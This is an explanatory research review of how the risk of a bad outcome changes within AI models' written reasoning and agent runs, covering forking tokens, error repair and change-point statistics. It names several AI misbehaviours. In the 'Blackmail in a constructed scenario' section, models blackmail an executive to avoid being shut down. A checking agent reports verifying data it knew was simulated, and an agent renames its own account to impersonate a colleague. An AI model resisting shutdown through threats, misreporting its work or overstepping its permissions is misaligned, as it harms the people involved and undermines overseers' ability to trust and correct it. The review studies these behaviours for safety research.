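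## Do a model's written reasoning and its harmful decisions turn on single sentences?

Shen and colleagues rarely saw a promising coding run collapse at one step. Researchers who resample written reasoning report abrupt changes more often. A reasoning model works through a problem in a written *chain of thought* before it answers a question or issues a command, and researchers can resample from any word or sentence in it. Resampling text doesn't require restoring files or containers, so some studies have used hundreds of continuations at each position. Most of this research measures which answer a model gives to a test question. A few experiments measure harmful decisions, all in artificial settings.

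### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* that a few *forking tokens* determine how a text ends. Sampling a different token at one of these points would often change the answer, whereas elsewhere it would usually change only the wording. To test this on GPT-3.5, they took one response to each question and, at every token position, sampled 30 continuations from each token that had at least a 5 percent probability of coming next.

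In one trivia question, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. At first the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and the distribution of answers collapsed to Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Other forks were less obvious. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

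Bigelow and colleagues tested a few dozen responses on each of seven tasks for abrupt changes:

| Task | Form of the answer | Responses with an abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through several flips | yes or no | 0% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | free text | 63% |
| Word problems in mathematics (AQuA) | multiple choice | 30% |
| Word problems in mathematics (GSM8k) | free text | 27% |
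| Questions from many subjects (MMLU) | multiple choice | 43% |
| Trivia that combines several facts (HotpotQA) | free text | 32% |
| Writing a short story | one of two given endings | 7% |

In most of the remaining responses, the model was confident of one answer throughout, so there was little change, either gradual or sudden.

With only 30 continuations per token, chance fluctuations can look like forks. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore took many more samples from two 8-billion-parameter models. On 100 multiple-choice questions, they sampled 200 continuations for each plausible next token, or each plausible next sentence for the model that wrote longer reasoning. For two questions, they sampled 1,000. Near a probability of 0.50, an estimate from 20 continuations has a standard error of 0.11, compared with 0.016 for an estimate from 1,000.

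Most of the fluctuations disappeared as the number of continuations grew, at the rate expected from sampling noise alone. The resulting curves were flat or drifted slowly for long stretches and changed sharply at a few forking points. The largest forks were therefore real, but the models were much less sensitive to individual words than the noisier curves had suggested.

A fork can be much smaller than a cliff. Bigelow and colleagues counted a fork wherever the distribution of answers shifted by more than a fixed threshold of 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. When an outcome has two possibilities, this shift is the change in probability. At the lowest threshold, curve B in the database example has five forks, although it is an erosion. Among the erosions that Shen and colleagues measured in real coding runs, the median largest rise was 0.16, so at least half of those curves would contain a fork at the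 0.15 threshold. Part of the apparent difference between reasoning and agent runs therefore comes from researchers using different thresholds for a sharp change.

### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the kinds of sentence that change a model's answer. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

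If the model simply writes the same sentence again, the new continuation reveals little about what the sentence contributed. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning, as judged by software that compares sentences. They define the *counterfactual importance* of sentence S as

importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | S replaced by something different) ‖ p(answer | S kept)].

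D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

A sentence can have high counterfactual importance even when it barely changes the risk. Suppose a model adopts a certain plan in nine of ten continuations, and fails 90 percent of the time with the plan but 10 percent of the time without it. The risk before the model adopts the plan is already 82 percent (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10), so adopting it adds only 8 percentage points, because the model was very likely to adopt it anyway. Counterfactual importance is high because it compares the 90 percent risk with the plan to the 10 percent risk without it.

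Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences, more than any other kind, but scored lower, perhaps because many only carried out an earlier plan.

In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The chance of a correct answer declined steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 while the model pursued the answer 20. At sentence 13 it started to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose sharply. The same chain of thought can contain both a gradual decline and a sudden recovery. Bogdan and colleagues mainly report averages for each kind of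 sentence, which do not show how often either pattern occurs.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found sharper jumps with a different method. They interrupted the model after every sentence and made it answer immediately. When one open-weight model solved mathematics problems, the largest increase in its confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. However, they kept only chains of thought that raised confidence by at least 0.5. A forced answer also measures what the model can already answer, which may differ from the answer its reasoning would eventually reach. When Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer at sentence 13 of the binary problem, accuracy was zero because the model had chosen the right method but not yet done the calculation. A jump measured this way may therefore mark the end of a calculation that an earlier sentence had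 made likely.

### Blackmail in a constructed scenario

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a harmful decision, using a scenario adapted from earlier research on whether models would harm a company to protect themselves. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. Alex reads that an executive named Kyle Johnson will erase it in seven minutes and that he is having an affair. The emails also rule out easier ways to stop the shutdown, because the chief executive is on a flight and only Kyle can enter the server room. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals.

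No real person was threatened, and the scenario was designed to elicit blackmail. It can show how a model reasons before it blackmails someone, but not how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. A separate model sorted the responses into six types, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as declaring survival the goal, noticing that the affair could be leverage, or making a plan.

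Counterfactual importance was similar for all these kinds of sentence. One reason is that a model often returns to an idea after a researcher has removed it. Macar and colleagues therefore measured each idea's *resilience*, the number of times they had to remove it before it stayed away:

1. They resampled the chain of thought from the sentence that expressed the idea.
2. They searched the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning.
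3. If that sentence was similar enough, they resampled again from there.
4. They counted the rounds until no similar sentence appeared.

Declarations such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Important planning sentences were harder to remove.

The researchers then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. By this stricter measure, self-preservation sentences had almost no effect, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. A divergence of that size would shift a yes-or-no outcome near 50 percent by two to four percentage points. Planning sentences scored higher, including one that proposed an email to Kyle threatening to expose the affair.

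The models' decisions therefore depended very little on writing down a wish to survive, though this doesn't show whether they had such a motive without stating it. The result for planning sentences is harder to interpret. The stricter measure compares the original with continuations in which nothing like the plan ever appears. A model that never plans to threaten Kyle is unlikely to threaten him, so part of the high score comes from how the comparison is set up.

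The resilience of plans also counts against the idea that they cause sudden jumps in risk. If the model keeps returning to a plan after the sentence stating it is removed, the model was probably likely to make that plan all along, and the risk was already high before the sentence. Macar and colleagues call these sentences "critical decision points", but they report averages for each kind of sentence and no risk curve for individual runs, so we can't tell from their results how many of the blackmail decisions involved a sudden jump in risk.

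Another of their experiments shows more directly that one sentence can change the outcome. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other contexts had little effect on average. Sentences the model itself had generated at that point in another continuation had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely.

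An effective insertion shows that the model could still have avoided blackmail at that point, but it doesn't show that the original sentence caused the blackmail. Macar and colleagues first inserted sentences at the five most important positions in each chain of thought, then found a similar pattern at random positions. The outcome may therefore have remained undecided at many points, which would be surprising if one early sentence had settled it.

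### Influences that build up gradually

Macar and colleagues found a gradual build-up when they studied misleading hints. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

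They then copied the first sentence of that chain into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the text. The increase was usually gradual, without a spike at any one sentence. An abstract of *Thought Branches* contrasts these "smooth and cumulative influences" with "single-step pivots".

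The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction, 30 percent less frequently when the prompt contained a hint. Without the hint, the model did not immediately reject any of the copied sentences as implausible.

These curves are not strictly risk curves, because the model wrote the text with the hint in the prompt and continued it without the hint. The two prompts give the model different probabilities for its next sentence, so the chance of the hinted answer no longer has to stay the same on average from one sentence to the next. If the hint slightly biases every sentence, the curve can climb steadily. The researchers also selected chains that ended in the hinted answer, which would make the average curve rise even without a bias. If they had kept the hint in the prompt,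 the curves would have started higher and might have had a different shape.

In a third experiment, on hiring discrimination, Macar and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They changed only the name on each resume, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings.

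Each group of sentences had a small average effect on the interview rate. The largest increase was 7.5 percentage points, after the model wrote a reminder that it was only deciding whether to interview the applicant. The largest decrease was 5.9 points, after it wrote that an applicant was bilingual. Differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the gap between applicants with names suggesting a Black woman and those with names suggesting a white man. The link was statistically significant for five of the eight resumes. The bias thus appears to work through many small changes in what the model mentions, although averages over hundreds of reasoning chains could hide large jumps in some of them.

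### Decisions made before the reasoning

A harmful decision may also be nearly settled before the model starts reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether four open-weight models would comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. They sampled eight chains of thought for each request, cut each chain at several points, and generated eight final responses from each cut.

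The measure of disagreement among the responses was 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. It is 1 when the responses split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After 20 percent of the reasoning, it averaged less than 0.2 for every model; a split of 95 to 5 would give 0.19. A simple classifier could also predict the decision fairly well from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning.

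These cases resemble the coding tasks that were almost certain to fail from the start. But the average covers many requests, some of them probably easy to classify, so decisions on borderline requests could still have changed later.

Ri and colleagues also examined places where the reasoning visibly changed direction, for instance from favouring refusal to favouring compliance. These changes appeared in 15 to 34 percent of the chains. The researchers generated 100 responses from just before each change and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71 to 92 percent of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the decision. About three quarters occurred when at least 95 percent of responses already agreed on the decision. At least for these requests, then, a sentence that reads like a change of mind is poor evidence that the model's decision changed.

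*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a closer link between the text and the model's internal state in two larger models answering test questions. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the internal state indicated a large shift in the expected answer. The two results are compatible because a response can contain one large shift and several inconsequential changes of direction elsewhere. Models may also be less certain about a difficult question than about whether to refuse a request.

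### Why one method finds both shapes

Resampling does not favour either gradual change or jumps. A jump appears when the model could plausibly write any of several continuations that lead to different outcomes, and then writes one of them, as it did with the two actresses' names. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) supports this explanation. Resampling mathematical reasoning at points where the model's uncertainty about the next token had just risen sharply produced more varied conclusions than resampling elsewhere.

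A curve rises gradually when something slightly biases many choices, none of which settles the outcome. The hints and applicants' names had this effect. The pressure in the blackmail scenario was also present throughout the chain of thought, so it could have worked the same way. The blackmail and hint experiments seem to differ partly because the blackmail experiment compares kinds of sentence, while the hint experiment follows an answer through a text. Plotting the chance of blackmail after each sentence, separately for each of the 80 chains of thought, would make the comparison fairer.

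### From written reasoning to agent runs

Findings about forks in short reasoning passages may not apply to agents. *Forking Fast* limited continuations to 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other, and a single step of an agent run can contain a chain of thought that long. If a researcher measures risk only between steps, many small shifts within the chain could add up to one large rise in risk without any single sentence being decisive.

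Agents also receive feedback. When GPT-3.5 wrote down the wrong actress, nothing outside the text could correct the error, but an agent that misdiagnoses a bug can still read another file or run a test that exposes the mistake. Such feedback could spread the rise in risk over more steps, as in the SymPy run where most continuations still succeeded after the agent's wrong diagnosis. It could also cause jumps, for example if the agent concludes from a misleading test result that its work is finished. None of these experiments compares the same model with and without feedback, so the net effect is unknown.

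The kind of outcome may matter too, since one word can settle a multiple-choice answer while a software repair may need several correct changes. But multiple choice alone does not explain the forks. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5, abrupt changes were about as common in mathematics problems with free answers as in those with multiple choice, and among the symbolic tasks they appeared only in the one with free answers. Nearly all of these tasks ended in one short answer, though, unlike most agent runs.

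Model size is another possible difference. The resampled curves come from GPT-3.5 and from models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, which are small or old by current standards. The blackmail experiment included much larger models but has no curves for individual runs. It also covered only one response per run, in which the model read the emails, reasoned and wrote its reply. The results are evidence about how a model reaches a harmful decision within one step, but they provide little evidence about how the risk of harm builds up over a long run.

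## Do small errors compound, or do agents recover from them?

An agent makes many small mistakes over a long run, and how much risk builds up depends on how many it repairs. If it repairs none, even a very accurate agent eventually fails. If it notices and repairs most of them, its risk can rise and fall several times in one run. In a recent count of more than a thousand errors, agents repaired about half, which slows compounding but doesn't stop it. The evidence is about failed tasks rather than harm.

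### The compounding formula

With an error rate e of 2 percent per step, the compounding formula (1 − e)^n gives an agent a 36 percent chance of completing n = 50 steps without an error. The formula predicts failure only if errors are independent and the agent never repairs one. LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same algebra. The chance of success falls to one half at a task length of ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e), which is 69 steps for an error rate of 1 percent and 693 steps for 0.1 percent. Improving accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent looks negligible on a short test, but it lets the agent manage tasks ten times as long. LeCun's pessimism therefore also depends on the assumption that e cannot keep falling.

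### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also tested whether the chance of error stays constant, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an early mistake did not by itself make later turns count as wrong.

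Seven open-weight models answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew longer. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect after a history of correct answers, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. But even these models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that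 a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have started fresh on each turn. Models without this training still deteriorated when prompted to reason step by step, and instructions to check the previous total had mixed results.

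This protection may be weaker for an agent at work. A model can recompute a sum from the words in its history, but an agent that misread a file 40 steps ago has to reopen the file to discover the mistake. The researchers looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled it. This is weak evidence, because they searched for descriptions of repeated mistakes, and an agent can repeat a mistake because its original cause is still there.

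Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption in a way that makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent errs on 1 percent of steps until its first error and on 20 percent afterward. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 0.99^100, or 37 percent, because the higher rate applies only after an error. But its average error rate over all 100 steps is about 8 percent, and putting that average into the formula would give a success rate of 0.03 percent. Later errors make no difference if the first is fatal, but if errors can be repaired, self-conditioning matters because it gives the agent more of them to repair.

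### Does the hazard change during a task?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of the compounding argument for whole agents. His model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

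Ord compared the constant-hazard model with results from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, on 170 tasks, many of them in software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in that data, had a half-life of 59 minutes. If its hazard were constant, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated that it reached that success rate on 15-minute tasks. Ord took the approximate fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

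A later analysis of METR's data used a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The best fit for most AI agents was a k of about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the hazard probably falls. On tasks four times as long as the half-life, a k of 0.6 implies a success rate of 20 percent instead of 6 percent. On tasks one tenth as long, it implies 84 percent instead of 93.

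*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length cannot reveal whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. One reason is that tasks differ in difficulty, a problem Ord raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of the tasks have a 10 percent chance of failure at every step and the other half have a 1 percent chance. The average hazard falls from 5.5 percent at the first step to 2.2 percent at step 21 because most of the surviving runs are by then on the easier tasks. Within each task, the hazard is constant. For a standard model of such differences, Zhao proves that the fitted k is only a lower limit on the true k, so a fit of 0.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard.

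Repeated attempts at the same task can separate the task's difficulty from what happens during a run. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, the evidence for a falling hazard disappeared, and the estimates suggested a rising hazard for several of the strongest models. But these estimates also assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

Zhao tested this assumption with chains of arithmetic. A model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and computed each new number from the previous one as x_k = a_k·x_{k−1} + b_k. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three more experiments, one with a different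 model, found gaps of 9.5 to 31.5 percentage points.

Most of the effect in the first model, and about half in the second, came from the longer lists of coefficients in the prompt. For the first model, these added only 144 tokens, far less than the lengths at which researchers usually expect performance to drop. When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate returned to about the short version's level.

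A longer task can therefore be riskier from its first step. On a risk curve, this would appear as a higher starting risk R_0, not as a rise at a later step. In the experiments' long runs, the hazard was higher in the second half than in the first for at least some problems. This contradicts a general decline in hazard, but the evidence covers only two open-weight models on a task with no tools or feedback. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints. This is simple for a chain of sums but much harder for an agent repairing software, where there may be no agreed correct state halfway through.

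### A model with repair

The second assumption, that agents never repair an error, is easier to reject. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop applications. Language models listed possible errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help, usually within two or three steps. In one run, an agent searching for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake one step later and returned to the airline's page three steps after that.

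A simple model shows how much repair matters. At any step a run is in one of three states:

- *Clean*: the run contains no unrepaired error. It becomes contaminated with probability e per step.
- *Contaminated*: the run contains an error that the agent could still repair. It becomes clean again with probability r per step and fails with probability f.
- *Failed*: the run cannot leave this state.

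If C_t and D_t are the shares of runs that are clean and contaminated after step t, then

C_{t+1} = (1 − e)·C_t + r·D_t

D_{t+1} = e·C_t + (1 − r − f)·D_t

and the remaining runs have failed. All runs start clean. With e = 0.02 and r = f = 0.15, an error is equally likely to end in repair or in failure, and half of the repairs come within two steps. This roughly matches what Duan and colleagues found. The table keeps e and f fixed and varies only the chance of repair.

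| Chance of repair per step (r) | Errors eventually repaired | Runs that fail by step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 58% |
| 0.035 | 19% | 51% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 36% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 17% |

The compounding formula gives a failure rate of 64 percent because it counts a run as failed from its first error. Allowing for the delay between error and failure lowers the rate to 58 percent, and repairing half of the errors lowers it to 36 percent.

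Errors still compound when an agent can repair some of them. If the agent repairs half of its errors, the failure rate among surviving runs soon settles at about 1 percent per step, which is close to the 2 percent error rate multiplied by the half it never repairs. In effect, repair lowers e in the formula. Over 500 steps, even an agent that repairs 80 percent of its errors avoids failure in only 14 percent of runs.

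The hazard in this model also rises early in a run, although the three rates stay constant. A run must become contaminated before it can fail, so no run fails at the first step. The hazard then climbs to just under 1 percent by step 10 and stays there. An early rise in hazard therefore does not by itself show that an agent is getting worse.

### Why failed runs contain so few repairs

Agents seem much worse at repairing errors when we look at failed runs. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the fault that led to the failure typically occurred 18 percent of the way through. When it came before the step that a human had labelled as the mistake, the median gap was three steps.

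In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the transcript contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of those 68 runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on anyway. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported that it had verified a list of nearby gyms.

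In 34 runs, the agents or the surrounding software responded to trouble, usually with a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the fault. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agent soon got stuck again.

This result counts less against the agents than it seems to, because the study recorded only faults that had led to a failure, which excluded any fault that an agent had fully repaired. The study's comparison with the human labels does contain some repairs. In 11 runs the recorded fault came after the labelled step, and in most of these the labelled step was a real error that the agents repaired before a different fault caused the failure. Some runs also ended early for a reason unrelated to the agents' mistakes. In over half of the 29 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter blocked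 a request, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

The three-state model shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of repairing each error. By step 50, it will have repaired about 15 percent of the errors in failed runs and 88 percent of those in the other runs. The agent is equally good at repair in both groups, but every failed run contains at least one unrepaired error.

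Duan and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in real data, with agents repairing an average of 72 percent of the errors in successful runs and 38 percent in unsuccessful ones. Part of this gap, perhaps most of it, would exist even if agents were no better at repair in successful runs.

### Recovery in successful runs

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents, 610 of which succeeded. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed every failed run. In 71 percent of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful repair attempts took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. In about a quarter of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps fixing the wrong problem.

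Some errors are hard to repair because nothing reveals them. In one run, an agent tried to switch to a project's repository directory. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a website in the wrong directory, and the first sign of the mistake came 21 steps later, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. In the three-state model, a silent error like this has a very low r.

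Zhao and colleagues also report that agents responded to a visible sign of error in 92 percent of successful runs but only 37 percent of failed ones, although such signs were about equally common in both. They conclude that recovery depends mainly on whether an agent acts on the signs. But in failed runs, they counted a response only if it came before the point after which they saw no correct recovery. Half of the failed runs had passed that point by about step 12, and the first visible sign typically came around step 16. Successful runs had no cut-off, so their agents had more time to respond.

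How often agents recover depends on the model and the environment. On desktop tasks in the study by Duan and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46 percent of its errors, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66 percent. On web tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 repaired only 33 percent. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a rate of about 19 percent for the small model Qwen3-8B, as judged by a language model. Qwen3-8B corrected all of its errors in only 14 percent of the runs that contained any. These rates are not strictly comparable because each study used its own definition of an error.

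Repairing most errors may not be enough for an agent to complete its task. In the study by Duan and colleagues, agents completed the task in 60 percent of runs where they repaired every error, 18 percent of runs where they repaired only some, and 21 percent of runs where they repaired none. Partial repair was no better than no repair, which would make sense if one remaining error is often enough to ruin the result. Some errors are harmless, though, since agents that repaired none still sometimes completed the task.

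Duan and colleagues found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76 percent of later errors of the same type but only 48 percent of those of a different type. They suggest that agents learn from their own repairs, in which case a history of repaired errors would have the opposite effect to the wrong answers in the self-conditioning experiment. A simpler explanation is that an error the agent has already repaired once is likely to be of a type that is easy to repair. Comparing recovery from the same type of error with and without an earlier repair would help to distinguish these explanations.

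All of these studies judge errors by their effect on the task. An agent that is good at getting past obstacles may complete more tasks but also do more damage, since some workarounds are harmful. For example, the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" did so instead of searching the company's directory for the real colleague.

### What recovery looks like on a risk curve

Rises and falls in risk must balance across all runs, and repairs cause some of the falls. Suppose a run in the three-state model is clean after step 19, becomes contaminated at step 20, and is clean again after step 22. Its risk of failing by step 50 changes as follows.

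| Errors eventually repaired | Risk after step 19 | After the error at step 20 | After the repair at step 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.38 | 0.99 | (no repair) |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

After the repair, the risk is slightly lower than before the error because fewer steps remain in which to make another one.

The same mistake raises the risk by 0.61 for an agent that never repairs its errors and by 0.17 for one that repairs 80 percent of them. Resampling accounts for the chance of repair because some continuations from just after the error include a repair. The size of the jump in risk therefore depends as much on the agent's ability to recover as on how serious the mistake looks.

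The risk curves that researchers have measured so far should rarely fall because of a repair, since they come from failed runs. In the model with 50 percent repair, a failed run contains an average of 0.18 repaired errors. Curves for successful runs should show many more falls, but if the agent recovers well, each fall would be small and take many continuations to detect.

In the model, an unrepaired error can also produce two jumps in risk. Suppose the only error in a 50-step run comes at step 9, 18 percent of the way through, and the run fails at step 12. With 50 percent repair, the error raises the risk from 0.31 to 0.64, and the failure raises it to 1. The second rise is slightly larger, so step 12 is the decisive step, even though the agent made its only mistake at step 9.

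## Can a statistical test tell a jump from a slope?

In the three-state model, the failure at step 12 raised the risk by only 0.03 more than the error at step 9. The model gives both rises exactly, but a researcher estimating them by resampling would need several thousand continuations from each prefix to be confident that the later rise was larger.

Tests can easily show that risk rose during a run, and they can find a large jump. They often cannot distinguish a small jump from a short slope, or identify which of several small rises was the largest. The evidence comes from failed coding tasks, test questions and simulations, not from cases of actual harm.

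### How many continuations one step needs

Each point on a measured curve is a count of bad endings among K continuations. If the true risk is R, the estimate has a standard error (its typical deviation by chance) of

√(R(1 − R)/K).

At a risk of 0.50, the standard error of the estimated risk is 0.18 with 8 continuations and 0.09 with 32. The rise between two prefixes is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large.

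Suppose a researcher wants to detect a rise from R_a to R_b. By convention, the test should have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. The number of continuations needed on each side is approximately

K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [R_a(1 − R_a) + R_b(1 − R_b)] / (R_b − R_a)².

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. For a rise from 0.25 to 0.75, K = 7.85 × 0.375 / 0.25, or about 12. (Exact tests for such small counts need a few more.)

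If the risk instead climbs evenly from 0.10 to 1.00 over 20 steps, each step adds 0.045. For a step near 0.50, K = 7.85 × 0.499 / 0.002025, or about 1,900. This rise is 11 times smaller but takes about 160 times as many continuations to detect, mainly because the formula divides by the square of the rise.

| Rise at one step | Continuations per side, one step tested | Continuations per side, 75 steps tested |
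|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 12 | 27 |
| 0.44 to 0.56 (step 4 of curve B) | 270 | 620 |
| 0.4775 to 0.5225 | 1,900 | 4,400 |

The last column corrects for searching a whole run. If a researcher tested each of 75 steps at the 5 percent level, about four would show a significant change by chance even if the risk never changed. Dividing the 5 percent among the 75 tests prevents this but more than doubles the number of continuations needed. For comparison, Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations for an entire curve.

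Finding no significant step is weak evidence that the risk rose gradually, because the risk may have jumped by an amount too small for the test to detect.

### Change-point detection

Testing each step separately wastes information, because neighbouring prefixes often have similar risks. *Change-point detection* uses the whole curve at once. The standard version works as follows:

1. Assume that the risk is constant within each segment of the run and jumps between segments. This is the *piecewise-constant* model.
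2. Give each segment a cost that measures how badly a constant fits it, such as the squared distances between the estimates and their average, divided by the noise variance.
3. Add a fixed penalty, β, for every jump. Without a penalty, the best fit would put a jump at every step.
4. Choose the set of jumps with the lowest total of costs and penalties.

Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, describe a common method, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty β for each jump. β is the natural logarithm of the number of measurements, or 4.6 for 100 measurements. They also note that a series of N measurements has 2^(N−1) possible sets of jumps, which is too many to check one by one even when N is 100.

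An algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), from *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), finds the best set without checking them all. It works through the curve from left to right. If F(v) is the lowest total for the first v measurements, then

F(v) = min over u < v of [F(u) + cost(u+1, …, v) + β],

where u is the position of the last jump before v. *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) also gives the rule that saves time. If F(u) + cost(u+1, …, v) is already at least F(v), the algorithm can discard u for good, because a last jump at v will always do at least as well. For an agent run of 75 steps, this computation takes almost no time compared with generating the continuations.

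Bigelow and colleagues used a Bayesian version to look for forking tokens. For each token, they measured how far the distribution of answers was from the distribution at the start. Their model then divided this series of distances into segments and fitted a separate straight line to each, so a segment could be sloped or level. They randomly sampled many possible segmentations to estimate the probability of each number of change points. They counted a response as having an abrupt change if the probability of at least one change point was above 90 percent.

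### How a slope becomes a staircase

A piecewise-constant model has no way to represent a slope, so it approximates one with a staircase. Suppose the risk rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, and a researcher runs K continuations from each. No step adds more than 0.01. A staircase with m equal levels has a total cost of 50K/m², plus β for each of its m − 1 jumps. Leaving chance variation aside, the best staircase has this many jumps:

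| Penalty per jump (β) | 10 continuations per step | 80 continuations per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 (BIC) | 5 | 11 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 400 | 0 | 2 |

The true curve has none of these jumps. More data makes the problem worse, because smaller departures from each level become large enough to justify another jump. A heavy enough penalty removes every jump, but it also removes the rise, leaving a flat line at 0.50. With a penalty of 100 and 10 continuations per step, the fitted curve jumps once, from 0.25 to 0.75. By the usual definition, this is a perfect cliff, although the true curve rises as gradually as possible.

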